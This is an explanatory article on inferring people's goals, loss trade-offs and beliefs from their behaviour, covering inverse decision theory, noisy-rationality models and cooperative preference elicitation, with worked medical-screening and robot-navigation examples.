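# Inferring human goals, beliefs and uncertainty from behaviour: inverse decision theory and noisy-rationality models in human-robot interaction

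## The inference problem and its basic terms

Statistics, economics, cognitive science and robotics all study how to infer a person's goals from behaviour. An observer records what someone does, assumes some link between what people want and how they act, and works backwards from the actions. Inverse decision theory (IDT) applies this method to yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, such as a doctor's decision to treat a patient, and infers how bad the doctor considers one of the two possible mistakes compared with the other. Noisy-rationality models apply it to sequences of actions, such as the steps of a walk, and assume that people take better actions more often than worse ones. Robots that work near people use such models to predict where a person will go and to decide how to help.

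A woman is crossing a room towards the door while a small robot crosses the same room. The robot's software predicts that she will walk straight ahead, but halfway there she turns left. She may be going to the desk by the wall. She may still want the door and have seen a coffee spill that the robot's camera missed. She may wrongly think that something blocks her path. Or the turn may mean very little, since nobody walks in perfectly straight lines. These explanations lead to different predictions. She will keep left if she is going to the desk, but curve back after a metre or so if she is walking round a spill.

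Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, studied almost exactly this case with a four-rotor drone. The drone flew dangerously close to the person when its predictions left out an obstacle that only she had noticed. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, begin with a woman who stops in the street, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be erratic, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter. They call the problem ill-posed because the actions alone do not determine the answer, so the observer also needs some prior knowledge of what people want and how they act.

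### Rewards, Q-values and losses

A reward function describes numerically how much a person wants different states and actions. It can be simple for someone walking to a known place. Fisac and colleagues set the reward to minus the distance walked and require the walk to end at the goal. Baker and colleagues give the figures in their mazes a small negative reward for every move, and for standing still, until they reach the goal.

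Whether a step is sensible depends on where it leads as well as on its immediate reward. The Q-value of an action is the total reward that a person can expect from taking it now and acting well afterwards. Suppose the door is 4 metres ahead of the woman and the desk is 4 metres to her left. If she wants the door, a one-metre step forward has a Q-value of −4, because she walks one metre now and three more later. A one-metre step to the left has a Q-value of about −5.1, because it leaves her 4.1 metres from the door. If she wants the desk, the two Q-values are swapped. The step to the left is therefore the best available action for one goal and wastes more than a metre for the other, and the robot can use this difference to learn about her goal. Under noisy rationality (also called Boltzmann rationality), the probability of an action grows exponentially with its Q-value, so a wasteful step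 is unlikely but possible. The rationality coefficient, or beta, sets how strongly the person favours better actions.

A single yes-or-no decision can be modelled more simply, usually with a loss, which is a reward with its sign reversed. The decision maker tries to keep the expected loss low, where the expected loss is the sum of each possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) uses the example of an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. A correct decision has a loss of 0. Treating a patient who is not having a heart attack, a false positive, has a loss of c, and failing to treat one who is, a false negative, has a loss of 1 − c, where the loss parameter c is between 0 and 1.

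Suppose the probability of a heart attack, given the evidence, is 0.3. For a doctor with c = 0.2, treating has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and not treating 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so she treats. For a colleague with c = 0.4, the losses are 0.28 and 0.18, so he does not. The doctors have the same evidence and probability and differ only in how they weigh the two mistakes, so an observer who knows the probability learns something about c from each decision. Without knowing it, the observer could not tell the first doctor from one with c = 0.4 who put the probability at 0.5, since both would treat. Standard IDT therefore takes the probabilities as given and recovers only the loss function. Laidlaw and Russell concede that observers rarely know the true probabilities in practice and would have to estimate them from other data.

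### Beliefs and partial observation

A belief is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. If a person can see the whole state, theorists model her situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions change the state, and rewards. If she cannot, she has to act on a belief that she forms from what she has observed. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this case by adding observations and the probability of each observation in each state.

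The doctor's problem is close to the smallest possible POMDP. Laidlaw and Russell give it two states ("yes" is correct, or "no" is correct) and two actions, and each patient's state is random and independent of what the doctor did with the last patient. Her belief reduces to a single number, the posterior probability q(x) that "yes" is correct given the evidence x. Baker and colleagues instead assume that the figures in their mazes have full perceptual access, so their beliefs always match the truth. They present this as a special case of a more general scheme, in which beliefs depend on what a person can see and on her general knowledge of the world.

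Full access is a convenient assumption, but it can fail in two ways in the room. The woman may know less than the robot, if she wrongly thinks that something blocks the path, or more, if she has seen the spill and the robot has not. In both cases, a robot that assumes her beliefs match its own map will judge her behaviour inefficient.

### Bayes' rule and the list of explanations

Observers who work with probabilities use Bayes' rule to weigh explanations. The probability of an explanation after an observation is proportional to its probability beforehand (the prior) times the probability of the observation if the explanation is true (the likelihood).

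For example, before the woman turns, the robot might give the door a probability of 0.8 and the desk 0.2. Under its model, she steps left with probability 0.1 if she is heading for the door and 0.7 if she is heading for the desk. When she steps left, the robot multiplies the two probabilities for each goal, which gives 0.08 for the door and 0.14 for the desk. It then divides each product by their sum, so the desk's probability rises to about 0.64.

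Suppose the designer also allows for a spill that the camera cannot see. The door's 0.8 splits into 0.72 for a clear floor and 0.08 for a spill, and the woman steps left with probability 0.7 if she is heading for the door and there is a spill. The products become 0.072, 0.056 and 0.14, and the probability of the desk falls to 52%, even though her behaviour is the same. Bayes' rule distributes probability only over the explanations the designer has listed, so a missing explanation stays at zero however long the robot watches.

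### Inverse reinforcement learning and identifiability

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed sequences of actions. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes its practical benefit: a designer can model another agent's preferences from behaviour instead of writing them down by hand. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem an early formal treatment and encountered a difficulty they called degeneracy, in which many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour equally good.

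A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind observed would determine it uniquely. Some failures of identifiability are harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) notes the same invariance in inverse optimization, a neighbouring field that estimates the objective behind observed decisions. The scale can be fixed by convention, and IDT does this by making the costs of the two mistakes sum to one.

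More data reduces the uncertainty that comes from a small sample, but it cannot separate explanations that predict the same data. Suppose a doctor saw only patients whose tests left no doubt about the diagnosis. She would treat those with a heart attack and send the others home, whatever her c, so an observer would learn no more about her trade-off from a million such decisions than from ten. The problem is worse when people make errors, because an observer who allows for errors may be unable to tell a person pursuing one goal badly from a person pursuing another goal well.

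### Four things called uncertainty

The woman may be uncertain about the world, such as whether the floor is wet or the door is locked. She may also be uncertain about her own preferences, such as whether she would rather leave or sit down. Her actions may be random, meaning that she would not always take the same step from the same spot, even with the same goal and knowledge. The robot is uncertain about her, and it can reduce this uncertainty just by continuing to watch her, even if she remains as unsure about the floor as before.

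The main families of methods differ in which of these they assume and which they estimate.

| Method | Her uncertainty about the world | Her uncertainty about her own preferences | Randomness of her actions | The observer's uncertainty about her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDT, standard form | Assumes that the observer knows the probabilities she faced | Assumes none | Assumes none: same evidence, same decision | Estimates which values of c fit her decisions |
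| Goal inference by inverse planning | Assumes none: she sees everything relevant | Assumes none | Assumes noisy rationality with a fixed beta | Estimates a probability for each goal |
| Motion prediction with model confidence | Assumes none | Assumes none | Estimates beta again at every step | Estimates probabilities for beta and for her future positions |
| Joint inference of goals and beliefs | Estimates what she believes | Assumes none | Assumes noisy rationality | Estimates a probability for each pair of goal and belief |

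Every family of models in the table assumes that the person knows what she wants. If she is still making up her mind, the models have to represent her indecision as something else, most likely noise. Some can also represent it as a change of goal. Baker and colleagues, for example, have a version in which the goal can switch partway along the path, but she still has one definite goal at each moment.

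The column for randomness also needs careful interpretation. When the woman walks round a spill that the robot hasn't detected, her steps look random to the robot but make sense to her. Fisac and colleagues therefore treat beta as model confidence, a measure of how well the robot's model explains her behaviour at that moment, rather than a measure of how rational she is.

### Two lineages

IDT came out of a practical difficulty in medicine. To find the best treatment strategy, an analyst needs to know how common a disease is, how often each test result occurs in sick and in healthy patients, and how bad each outcome would be (its loss). In *Inverse decision theory*, Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006) observed that the probabilities can often be obtained but the losses are hard to specify, especially when patients' health and money both count. They took the accepted procedure for diagnosing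 and treating precancerous lesions of the cervix, estimated the probabilities from data, and looked for the losses for which that procedure is optimal. Swartz, Cox and colleagues had proposed the method as a way to bound relative costs in an earlier conference abstract, *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio*.

Davies, Cox and colleagues (2007), in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis*, distinguish two uses of such a region. An analyst who takes the procedure to be optimal can use the region to infer the losses behind it, while one who doesn't can use it to see what someone would have to value for the procedure to be right, and ask whether those values are reasonable. The distinction matters because the same five researchers reached opposite conclusions in their two journal papers. In 2006 they found evidence for the current standard of care.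 In 2007 they found that it was probably not optimal, and that a rule requiring a confirmatory biopsy after every positive Pap smear was better. An observer who had assumed that established practice was optimal would have inferred doctors' values from a procedure that may not serve those values. Laidlaw and Russell later applied IDT to machine learning and asked how many decisions an observer needs to see.

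Noisy rationality comes from the study of choice. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce published *Individual Choice Behavior*, which contains what Decision Science News describes as the ratio rule. Under this rule, the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the summed strengths of all the options. With strengths of 3 and 1, a person picks the stronger option three times in four. If strength grows exponentially with value, Luce's rule becomes the noisy-rationality assumption. In Access Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden credits Thurstone, Marschak and Luce with the ideas he made usable on real data. According to Nobel Prize's *Daniel L. McFadden*, he developed his method, conditional logit analysis, in the 1970s, and it helped predict how many people would use public transport.

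McFadden's probabilities describe a population in which, at a given fare, some people take the train and others drive because their tastes differ. A robot's model applies the same mathematics to one person and treats the variation as randomness in that person's actions.

Cognitive science supplied the link to sequences of actions. Baker and colleagues proposed that people understand one another by inverse planning, in which the observer assumes that others plan approximately rationally and uses Bayes' rule to infer their goal from their actions. Fisac and colleagues, who cite both econometrics and cognitive science as support, gave the drone the same kind of model.

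Laidlaw and Russell do not use noisy rationality to model doctors because it treats errors as random. They argue that a doctor who always overlooks the same test result errs in a consistent direction, which no value of beta can describe. They assume instead that she picks the best rule from a limited set, such as the rules that use only blood pressure and heart rate.

### The order of work

In either lineage, the analyst first chooses a human model by listing the possible goals or losses and deciding what the person can see and what form her errors take. The analyst then fits the model, which can produce either a single best estimate or a probability for each candidate. The difference matters to anyone relying on the result. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* points out that the standard fit in inverse optimization gives no measure of its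 uncertainty, and that a different fitting criterion yields a different estimate.

The analyst then has to test the model by checking whether other parameter settings would have produced the same behaviour and whether the fitted settings predict new behaviour. A close fit to past actions is weak evidence that the fitted settings are the only ones that explain those actions, or that they will predict new ones.

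A robot should act on the answer only then. Fisac and colleagues set a 1% threshold for the predicted probability of a collision in their drone's planning, and they state that any such guarantee depends on the model behind it. How much the robot needs to infer also depends on its task. It needs to distinguish the desk from the spill to open the door for the woman, but it hardly needs to do so to keep out of her way for the next second, since both take her to the left.

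## Estimating a trade-off from yes-or-no decisions

The first IDT studies examined the standard of care for precancerous lesions of the cervix, which is a sequence of three tests. A woman first has a Pap smear, a laboratory test on cells from the cervix. If it is positive, a doctor examines her cervix under magnification (a colposcopy). If that is also positive, she has a biopsy, and doctors treat her only if the biopsy is positive. In their 2004 abstract, Swartz and colleagues assumed that this sequence was the best one available and worked out what the costs and losses would have to be for that to be true.

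### The region of losses behind a screening rule

At the last step, a doctor could skip the biopsy and treat every woman with a positive colposcopy. Suppose, for simplicity, that half of these women are healthy and that a biopsy never errs. Let L be the net loss from treating a healthy woman and b the incremental cost of a biopsy, with money and discomfort counted together. If the doctor skips the biopsy, the average loss per woman is L/2, because half of the treatments are needless. If the doctor does the biopsy, the loss is b per woman, so the biopsy is worth doing only if L is more than 2b. Swartz and colleagues used error rates from the literature and from a sample of 624 women, and found that treating straight after a positive colposcopy is better if L is less than 1.4b.

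An analyst can compare the accepted procedure with every other rival in the same way. An expected loss is a sum of losses weighted by probabilities, so if the probabilities are fixed, each comparison gives a linear inequality in the losses. Together, the inequalities define the region containing the combinations of losses for which no rival does better than the accepted procedure.

A region yields only bounds. Swartz and colleagues used linear programming, a standard method for finding extreme values under linear constraints, to show that the ratio of cost to benefit was at least 0.0862. If this ratio has its usual meaning, the net harm of treating a healthy patient divided by the net benefit of treating a sick one, it equals c/(1 − c). Then c is at least 0.079, and anyone for whom the procedure is optimal considers a missed case at most 11.6 times as bad as a needless treatment. This bound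 describes doctors' values only if the procedure is optimal, which Davies and colleagues later came to doubt.

The region is also wide because a few tests with a few possible results can produce only a few different probabilities of disease. Suppose the only possible probabilities are 0.02, 0.3 and 0.8, and a doctor treats at 0.3 and 0.8. Any treatment threshold above 0.02 and no higher than 0.3 would lead to the same decisions, so the range would stay the same however many patients an observer watched her treat. To narrow it, the observer needs decisions about patients whose evidence varies more finely.

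### From four costs to one number

Laidlaw and Russell study decisions of that kind. Their emergency doctor sees a stream of patients, each with evidence x, and decides each time whether to treat for a heart attack. There are four possible outcomes, so a full description of her losses has four entries, which together form a cost matrix. Suppose that in some arbitrary unit they are:

| | Patient is having a heart attack | Patient is not |
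|---|---|---|
| Doctor treats | 10 | 2 |
| Doctor does not treat | 28 | 0 |

Even the correct treatment carries a loss here, since the patient still has a heart attack and the drugs have side effects. The doctor cannot change which column a patient belongs to, so subtracting 10 from both entries in the first column lowers the expected loss of treating and of not treating by the same amount and leaves her choice unchanged. This leaves a loss of 18 for a missed heart attack and 2 for a needless treatment. Dividing both by their sum, 20, changes only the unit. The matrix is now 0 for a correct decision, 0.9 for a false negative and 0.1 for a false positive, so c = 0.1.

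In general, c is the extra loss from a false positive divided by the sum of the extra losses from both kinds of mistake. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the reduced matrix ranks all decision rules in the same order as the original. The reduction works whenever each mistake is worse than the correct decision for the same patient.

An observer who recovers c has therefore learned less than the full matrix. A doctor whose losses were all a hundred times larger would have the same c and make the same decisions, but would pay more for a more accurate test, because the test's value depends on the size of the losses as well as their ratio. The observer cannot infer that size from yes-or-no decisions about treatment.

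### The threshold rule

With losses in this form, treating a patient has an expected loss of c × (1 − q(x)), because treatment is a mistake only if there is no heart attack. Not treating has an expected loss of (1 − c) × q(x). Treating is at least as good when

c × (1 − q(x)) ≤ (1 − c) × q(x).

The term −c × q(x) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves c ≤ q(x). The optimal rule is therefore to decide "yes" if q(x) is at least c.

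So the loss parameter is also a probability threshold. A doctor who considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as a needless treatment should treat anyone whose probability of a heart attack is 10% or more.

An observer can infer the treatment threshold c from the doctor's decisions. It is at most the probability of any patient she treats and above that of any patient she sends home. Suppose she treats patients at 0.60, 0.22 and 0.13 and sends home patients at 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02. Then c is above 0.08 and at most 0.13, and any value in that interval is consistent with all her decisions. The decisions at 0.08 and 0.13 set these limits, and the others don't narrow them further. For example, she would have treated the patient at 0.60 for any c up to 0.60.

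This makes the estimate precise if the model is right, but the method can fail if the model is wrong. If the same doctor, tired at the end of a shift, sends home one patient at 0.40, no value of c fits all seven decisions, and the basic method cannot treat that decision as a slip.

### How many decisions an observer needs

The interval shrinks only when a patient arrives whose probability falls inside it, so the number of decisions the observer needs depends on how common such patients are. Laidlaw and Russell measure this with a quantity p_c. Let ε (epsilon) be the precision the observer wants. The theorem requires that the chance that a patient's probability lies between c and c + ε is at least p_c × ε, and the same must hold between c − ε and c. So p_c is a lower limit on the density of patients near the doctor's threshold, and like any density it can be greater than 1.

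If δ (delta) is the acceptable probability of missing the target precision, and log is the natural logarithm, then it is enough to observe

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

decisions. The proof is short. Any estimate that fits the decisions lies within ε of c if the observer has seen at least one patient in each of the two bands. The probability that m patients all miss a given band is at most (1 − p_c ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−m p_c ε). Requiring this to be at most δ/2 for each band keeps the total probability of failure below δ, and solving for m gives the formula.

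Suppose q is uniform, so that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally common among the patients. A band of width 0.05 then contains 5% of them, and p_c = 1. For a precision of 0.05 with 95% confidence, the observer needs log(40)/0.05 decisions, which rounds up to 74. If instead most patients are obviously well or obviously ill, and each band between these extremes contains only one patient in 200, then p_c = 0.1 and the number rises to 738. In a department that sees twenty such patients a day, the observation would take about five weeks instead of four days.

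In the uniform case, raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases the number of decisions needed from 74 to 106, while tightening the precision from 0.05 to 0.01 increases it to 369. The extra precision may be necessary for a doctor with a low c. If c is estimated at 0.1 but could be off by 0.05, the doctor may consider a missed heart attack roughly 6 to 19 times as bad as a needless treatment. With a precision of 0.01, the range is roughly 8 to 10.

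The observer can't calculate p_c beforehand without knowing c, so the formula is more useful for planning than for reporting a result. After observing the decisions, the observer can read the precision directly from the interval between the highest probability at which the doctor said "no" and the lowest at which she said "yes". If she never errs and the probabilities are right, c lies inside that interval.

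### Why clear cases reveal nothing

Laidlaw and Russell prove that, for any estimation method, there are decision problems in which it needs a number of decisions proportional to log(1/δ)/(p_c × ε). This lower bound matches the upper bound up to a constant factor, so no other method could do much better.

The reason is easiest to see with two doctors whose values of c differ by slightly more than 2ε. They disagree only about patients whose probabilities lie between their thresholds. Until such a patient arrives, their records are identical, and any method must give the same estimate for both. Because their values are more than 2ε apart, that estimate is off by more than ε for at least one of them. The observer has to wait for a patient between the thresholds, and the wait is longer when such patients are rarer.

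If the evidence always settles the diagnosis, a doctor with c = 0.2 and another with c = 0.8 always make the same decisions. Any estimate of c based on those decisions is therefore at least 0.3 away from the true value for one of them. Laidlaw and Russell state as a corollary of the lower bound that c is not identifiable without uncertainty in the decision problem.

They point out that this contradicts the common intuition that people's preferences should be harder to learn when those people cannot see the whole situation. The doctor's uncertainty about the patient helps the observer learn her preferences, but the observer's own uncertainty about q(x) makes the problem harder. The most uncertain cases are also not always the most informative. A patient at 0.5 is the most uncertain case possible, but a doctor with c = 0.1 treats him without hesitation, so an observer who already suspects that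 her threshold is low learns almost nothing from the decision.

### Letting the machine choose the cases

If informative patients are rare, an observer can look for them instead of waiting. Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo (2023), in *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences*, let a machine choose cases for an expert to classify. They argue that people are better at deciding particular cases than at reasoning about such preferences in the abstract, so they infer the expert's trade-off from her decisions instead of asking her to state it.

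They describe the exchange as a game, a special case of the assistance games that a later section covers. Only the expert knows her threshold, c. Both players' payoff is minus the distance between the machine's final estimate and c. The machine begins with a uniform prior over c from 0 to 1 and presents a case whose probability is the median of its current distribution. If the expert says "yes", c must be at or below that probability, so the machine discards everything above it. If she says "no", it discards everything below. It then repeats the step with the remaining range.

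For the doctor with c = 0.1, the machine presents patients at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 in turn, and she treats all three. She sends the next patient, at 0.0625, home. After these four answers, c lies between 0.0625 and 0.125, and the midpoint, 0.094, is at most 0.031 from the true value. Three answers would have left a possible error of 0.0625, so four is the smallest number that guarantees a precision of 0.05 from a uniform prior.

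Robertson and colleagues prove that no strategy has a lower expected error than halving the interval with each question, given a uniform prior and error-free answers. If the machine splits the remaining interval at a fraction t of its length, the threshold is in the lower part with probability t and in the upper part with probability 1 − t. These parts have relative lengths t and 1 − t, so the expected relative length of the new interval is t² + (1 − t)², which is smallest at t = 1/2. Splitting at 0.2 would leave 68% of the interval on average instead of half.

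The gap between the two approaches widens with the precision required. When cases arrive at random, an observer has to double the number of decisions to halve the error, whereas bisection needs only one more answer. For a precision of 0.001, the passive formula gives 3,689 decisions in the uniform case, and bisection needs nine.

The comparison assumes, however, that the machine can find a case with any given probability. A large archive of patient records may contain a few suitable cases even if only one patient in 200 is close to the threshold, and searching the archive takes much less time than five weeks on the ward. If the archive contains only clear cases, choosing among them doesn't help, because every doctor classifies them the same way.

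### Experts who make mistakes or disagree

Simple bisection is even more fragile than the passive method. One wrong answer makes the machine discard the half of the interval that contains c, and nothing it learns afterwards can bring that half back. Robertson and colleagues therefore use probabilistic bisection, which shifts probability between the two sides without reducing either to zero. If the machine assumes that each answer is correct with probability α, it multiplies the density on the side that the answer favours by 2α and the density on the other side by 2(1 − α). (Their printed algorithm has the two sides the wrong way round, although their explanation of what an answer implies is correct.)

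With α = 0.75, a "yes" at 0.5 raises the probability that c is below 0.5 to 75% and moves the median to 1/3. A second "yes", at 1/3, moves the median to about 0.22, whereas two "yes" answers in error-free bisection would move it to 0.125. If the expert's error rate is constant and below one half, the error in the estimate still shrinks geometrically, though more slowly than with perfect answers.

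Real experts may not err at a constant rate. Robertson and colleagues prove that if an expert becomes more likely to say "yes" as the probability rises, she behaves exactly like someone who draws a new threshold at random for each case. For example, an expert who gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time behaves like one who uses her true threshold in half of cases, says "yes" regardless of the probability in a quarter, and says "no" regardless in the remaining quarter. A panel of doctors fits the same description, because picking a member at random also picks a threshold.

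With a panel of doctors, the machine can look for the median threshold. Suppose three doctors have thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. At 0.15 only one of them would treat, and at 0.25 two would, so the majority vote switches at 0.2, the median. Voting also prevents any doctor from pulling the result towards her own view by answering dishonestly. Bisection does not show whether the median of several doctors' trade-offs is the right one for a hospital to adopt.

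These experts are harder to learn from near the threshold, where their answers are close to a coin toss. The machine therefore shows several similar cases until either "yes" or "no" leads by enough to trust the majority. Under Robertson and colleagues' stopping rule, if the machine accepts a 5% risk of a wrong verdict at each step, even an expert who gives the same answer every time has to classify ten similar cases before the machine moves on. Four steps then take at least forty answers, not far below the 74 that passive observation of a perfect doctor requires. The machine needs far fewer answers only when the expert rarely errs or when it already knows the expert's error rate.

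### A test on breast-cancer data

Robertson and colleagues first compared the two approaches on artificial problems with simulated experts. Some experts answered wrongly a quarter of the time, some changed their threshold from case to case, and some misjudged how the evidence bears on the answer. Choosing the cases reduced the error faster for all three kinds of expert.

The next experiment used the Breast Cancer Wisconsin Diagnostic dataset, which contains 569 cases with 30 measured features each. The decision makers were again simulated, and each based its decisions on a random subset of the features, to imitate a doctor who has only part of the evidence. The error is the distance between the estimated threshold and the reference threshold, averaged over 30 runs.

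| Features available to the decision maker | Ordinary IDT, 15 cases | Ordinary IDT, 30 cases | Cooperative IDT, 15 cases | Cooperative IDT, 30 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.176 | 0.174 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 25 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| 30 | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.048 | 0.047 |

With 15 features and 15 cases, choosing the cases cut the error from 0.176 to 0.063, and the advantage is similar in every row. Doubling the number of cases hardly improved ordinary IDT, even for decision makers with all 30 features, although the theory for optimal decision makers suggests that the error should roughly halve. This may be because most diagnoses are clear from the features, so 15 more cases seldom include one near the threshold.

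Cooperative IDT also fell well short of its theoretical rate. Fifteen error-free bisections would leave an error below 0.00002, but the actual errors were around 0.05 and mostly stayed there with 30 cases. Something other than the number of answers must have limited the precision. The machine could only pick the closest match from a fixed set of cases, and Robertson and colleagues had estimated the reference threshold by running ordinary IDT on the entire training set.

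The experiment therefore supports choosing which cases to ask about when answers are scarce, but it is weak evidence about doctors. Robertson and colleagues name the lack of real human subjects as the main limitation of their work. A doctor classifying records for a machine, with no patient in front of her, might also be more willing to send a borderline case home.

### Where the probabilities come from

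Every estimate of c so far has needed the value of q(x) for each case. Laidlaw and Russell reply that an analyst can estimate these probabilities from other data. This is reasonable, but their bounds on the number of decisions do not account for errors in those estimates, which directly affect the estimate of c. Suppose the doctor switches at a true probability of 0.1, but the analyst's statistical model gives those patients a probability of 0.2. The analyst will conclude that c = 0.2, and more decisions will only increase the analyst's confidence in that value. It implies that the doctor considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as a needless treatment, when she actually considers it nine times as bad.

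Suitable data can also be scarce just below the doctor's threshold, where the analyst needs them most, because a hospital may never find out whether a patient it sent home was having a heart attack. Davies and colleagues had more complete data for their cervical study, with a Pap smear, a colposcopy and a disease state for every woman in their data. The disease state came from a biopsy that was read at least twice, and a third time if the first two readings disagreed.

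They and Swartz and colleagues also treated the probabilities as estimates, which is more cautious than the later theory. They estimated the tests' error rates by Bayesian methods and carried the remaining uncertainty through to the region of losses. An analyst could do the same for an individual doctor by recomputing the interval for c under many plausible versions of q(x) and reporting how much it changes. This would account for errors in the analyst's probabilities, but not for the doctor's own errors. If she ignores some of the evidence or misjudges the probabilities, she may switch at a point that does not match her trade-off.

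## Correcting for ignored evidence and wrong probabilities

An observer who knows which evidence a doctor ignores can correct for it. Laidlaw and Russell model such a doctor as picking the rule with the lowest expected loss for her own c from a hypothesis class, the set of decision rules she considers. A doctor who never looks at the ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, considers only rules that depend on other things, such as blood pressure and heart rate. The rule she picks may be much worse than the best possible one.

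Suppose that patients have either normal or poor vital signs, and that a fifth of each group has an abnormal ECG. The doctor has c = 0.15 and ignores the ECG.

| Vital signs | ECG | Probability of a heart attack, all evidence | Probability from vital signs alone | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Clear | 0.02 | 0.10 | Send home |
| Normal | Abnormal | 0.42 | 0.10 | Send home |
| Poor | Clear | 0.08 | 0.20 | Treat |
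| Poor | Abnormal | 0.68 | 0.20 | Treat |

If the observer uses the probabilities from all the evidence, the clinician appears to treat a patient at 0.08 and send home one at 0.42, which no threshold can explain. With the probabilities from vital signs alone, she treats at 0.20 but not at 0.10, so c is above 0.10 and at most 0.20.

### The induced posterior probability

Laidlaw and Russell extend this correction to other hypothesis classes. If the doctor always picks the best rule in her class for each value of c, she treats a given patient when c is near 0 and eventually stops as c rises. The value of c at which she stops is the patient's induced posterior probability. If the class contains every possible rule, this is the ordinary posterior probability q(x). If it contains every rule that uses only certain features, this is the probability given those features, as in the table.

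The definition works only if the decision for each patient switches once as c rises. Laidlaw and Russell therefore take the rules that are best in the class for some value of c and require this subset to be monotone, meaning that for any two of its rules, one treats everyone the other treats, and possibly more. Raising c can then only remove patients from treatment. A doctor who considers two rules, "treat if the ECG is abnormal" and "treat if blood pressure is low", can violate this condition, because switching between them adds some patients and removes others. The condition always holds for rules that compare a single score with a threshold, and for the set of all rules that use a fixed group of features.

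The observer can then estimate c as before, using induced posteriors in place of ordinary ones. The earlier bound on the number of decisions still holds, with p_c now meaning the density of induced posteriors near c. A known restriction therefore does not in itself require more data, although the density may be higher or lower than for a doctor who uses all the evidence. The restriction can even help the observer, for example when a scan would settle every diagnosis. The observer could then learn nothing about c from a perfect doctor's decisions, but a doctor who ignores the scan is still uncertain and has to weigh the two mistakes.

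### When the observer does not know what she ignores

The observer usually has to guess which evidence the doctor uses. Laidlaw and Russell represent the possibilities with a family of hypothesis classes, for example one class for each subset of the features. Another of their families has one class for each way of weighting the features, which covers a doctor who gives some symptoms too much weight. The doctor uses the best rule in one of these classes, and the observer has to find a class and a value of c that together fit her decisions.

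In the example, she treats at 0.08 and sends home at 0.42, which shows that she does not use all the evidence. But an observer who has seen only the first and last kinds of patient in the table cannot tell whether she uses everything, only the vital signs or only the ECG. Each possibility allows a different range for c.

To guarantee an answer, Laidlaw and Russell need a condition on how closely rules in one class can match a rule from another. The minimum disagreement between the doctor's rule and another class is the share of patients on whom her rule differs from the closest rule in that class. The family is MD-smooth if changing the doctor's c by t multiplies this share by at most 1 + αt. With α = 2 and a change of 0.05, the share can grow by at most a tenth.

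If a doctor's c rises from 0.10 to 0.12, she stops treating a small group of patients, of whom between 10% and 12% are having heart attacks, whichever features she uses. The smoothness condition ensures that if a class contains a rule that closely imitates hers at 0.10, it also contains one that does so at 0.12. Switching between these two rules removes nearly the same patients from treatment, with nearly the same share of heart attacks, and so implies nearly the same c.

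This correction takes more data. The sufficient number of decisions now grows with the variety of rules in the family and with 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. The theorem leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, but its proof gives an idea of the scale. For a precision of 0.05, with p_c = 1 and a moderate α, the proof requires the fitted rule to differ from the doctor's on at most one patient in 14,400. An observer would need about 43,000 decisions for a 95% chance of seeing even one disagreement that rare, compared with the 74 that are enough for a perfect doctor. The proof may well require more than is necessary. Laidlaw and Russell show that some problems need a number proportional to 1/ε², but they leave the exact requirement open.

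If the doctor uses only a few features of a long patient record, the observer can look for the smallest subset that explains her decisions. The number of decisions the observer needs to see then grows with the number of features she uses times the logarithm of the number available. Going from 30 available features to 60 raises that logarithm by only a fifth.

### Two cases that no amount of data can settle

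Laidlaw and Russell also construct a problem in which smoothness fails. Every patient has two test scores, which are either both positive or both negative. One doctor looks only at the first score and has c = 0.4, and another looks only at the second and has c = 0.6. Laidlaw and Russell choose the probabilities of disease so that each doctor's best rule is to treat when the score she sees is positive. The two doctors therefore treat exactly the same patients, even though the first thinks a missed case is the worse mistake and the second thinks a needless treatment is. Smoothness requires the minimum disagreement after a small change in c to be no more than some multiple of its value before the change. It fails here because the minimum disagreement is zero at these values of c and becomes positive as soon as c changes.

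An observer who avoids hypothesis classes, and assumes only that the doctor's expected loss is within some small amount of the lowest possible, cannot always recover c. Suppose only 0.4% of patients have probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, spread evenly, and everyone else is a clear case. A doctor with c = 0.7 who treats from 0.3 upwards adds only 0.0008 to her average loss per patient. If the observer allows for that much extra loss, her decisions fit c = 0.3 and c = 0.7 equally well, however many the observer sees. To recover c, the observer has to assume something about how she errs as well as how much loss her errors cause.

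### Misjudged probabilities look like different values

A model with a restricted hypothesis class allows the doctor to ignore evidence or weigh it badly, but it still assumes that she sets her threshold correctly. If she uses only blood pressure, the model assumes she knows how likely a heart attack is at each blood pressure. Real doctors may get these probabilities wrong, and then an observer cannot separate what they believe from what they value using their decisions alone.

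A doctor with c = 0.1 considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as a needless treatment, so she treats when she believes the odds of a heart attack are at least 1 to 9. If she overestimates every patient's risk by doubling the true odds, she treats when the true odds are at least 1 to 18, a probability of 1/19, or about 0.053. An observer who uses the true probabilities concludes that c = 1/19 and that she considers a missed heart attack 18 times as bad as a needless treatment.

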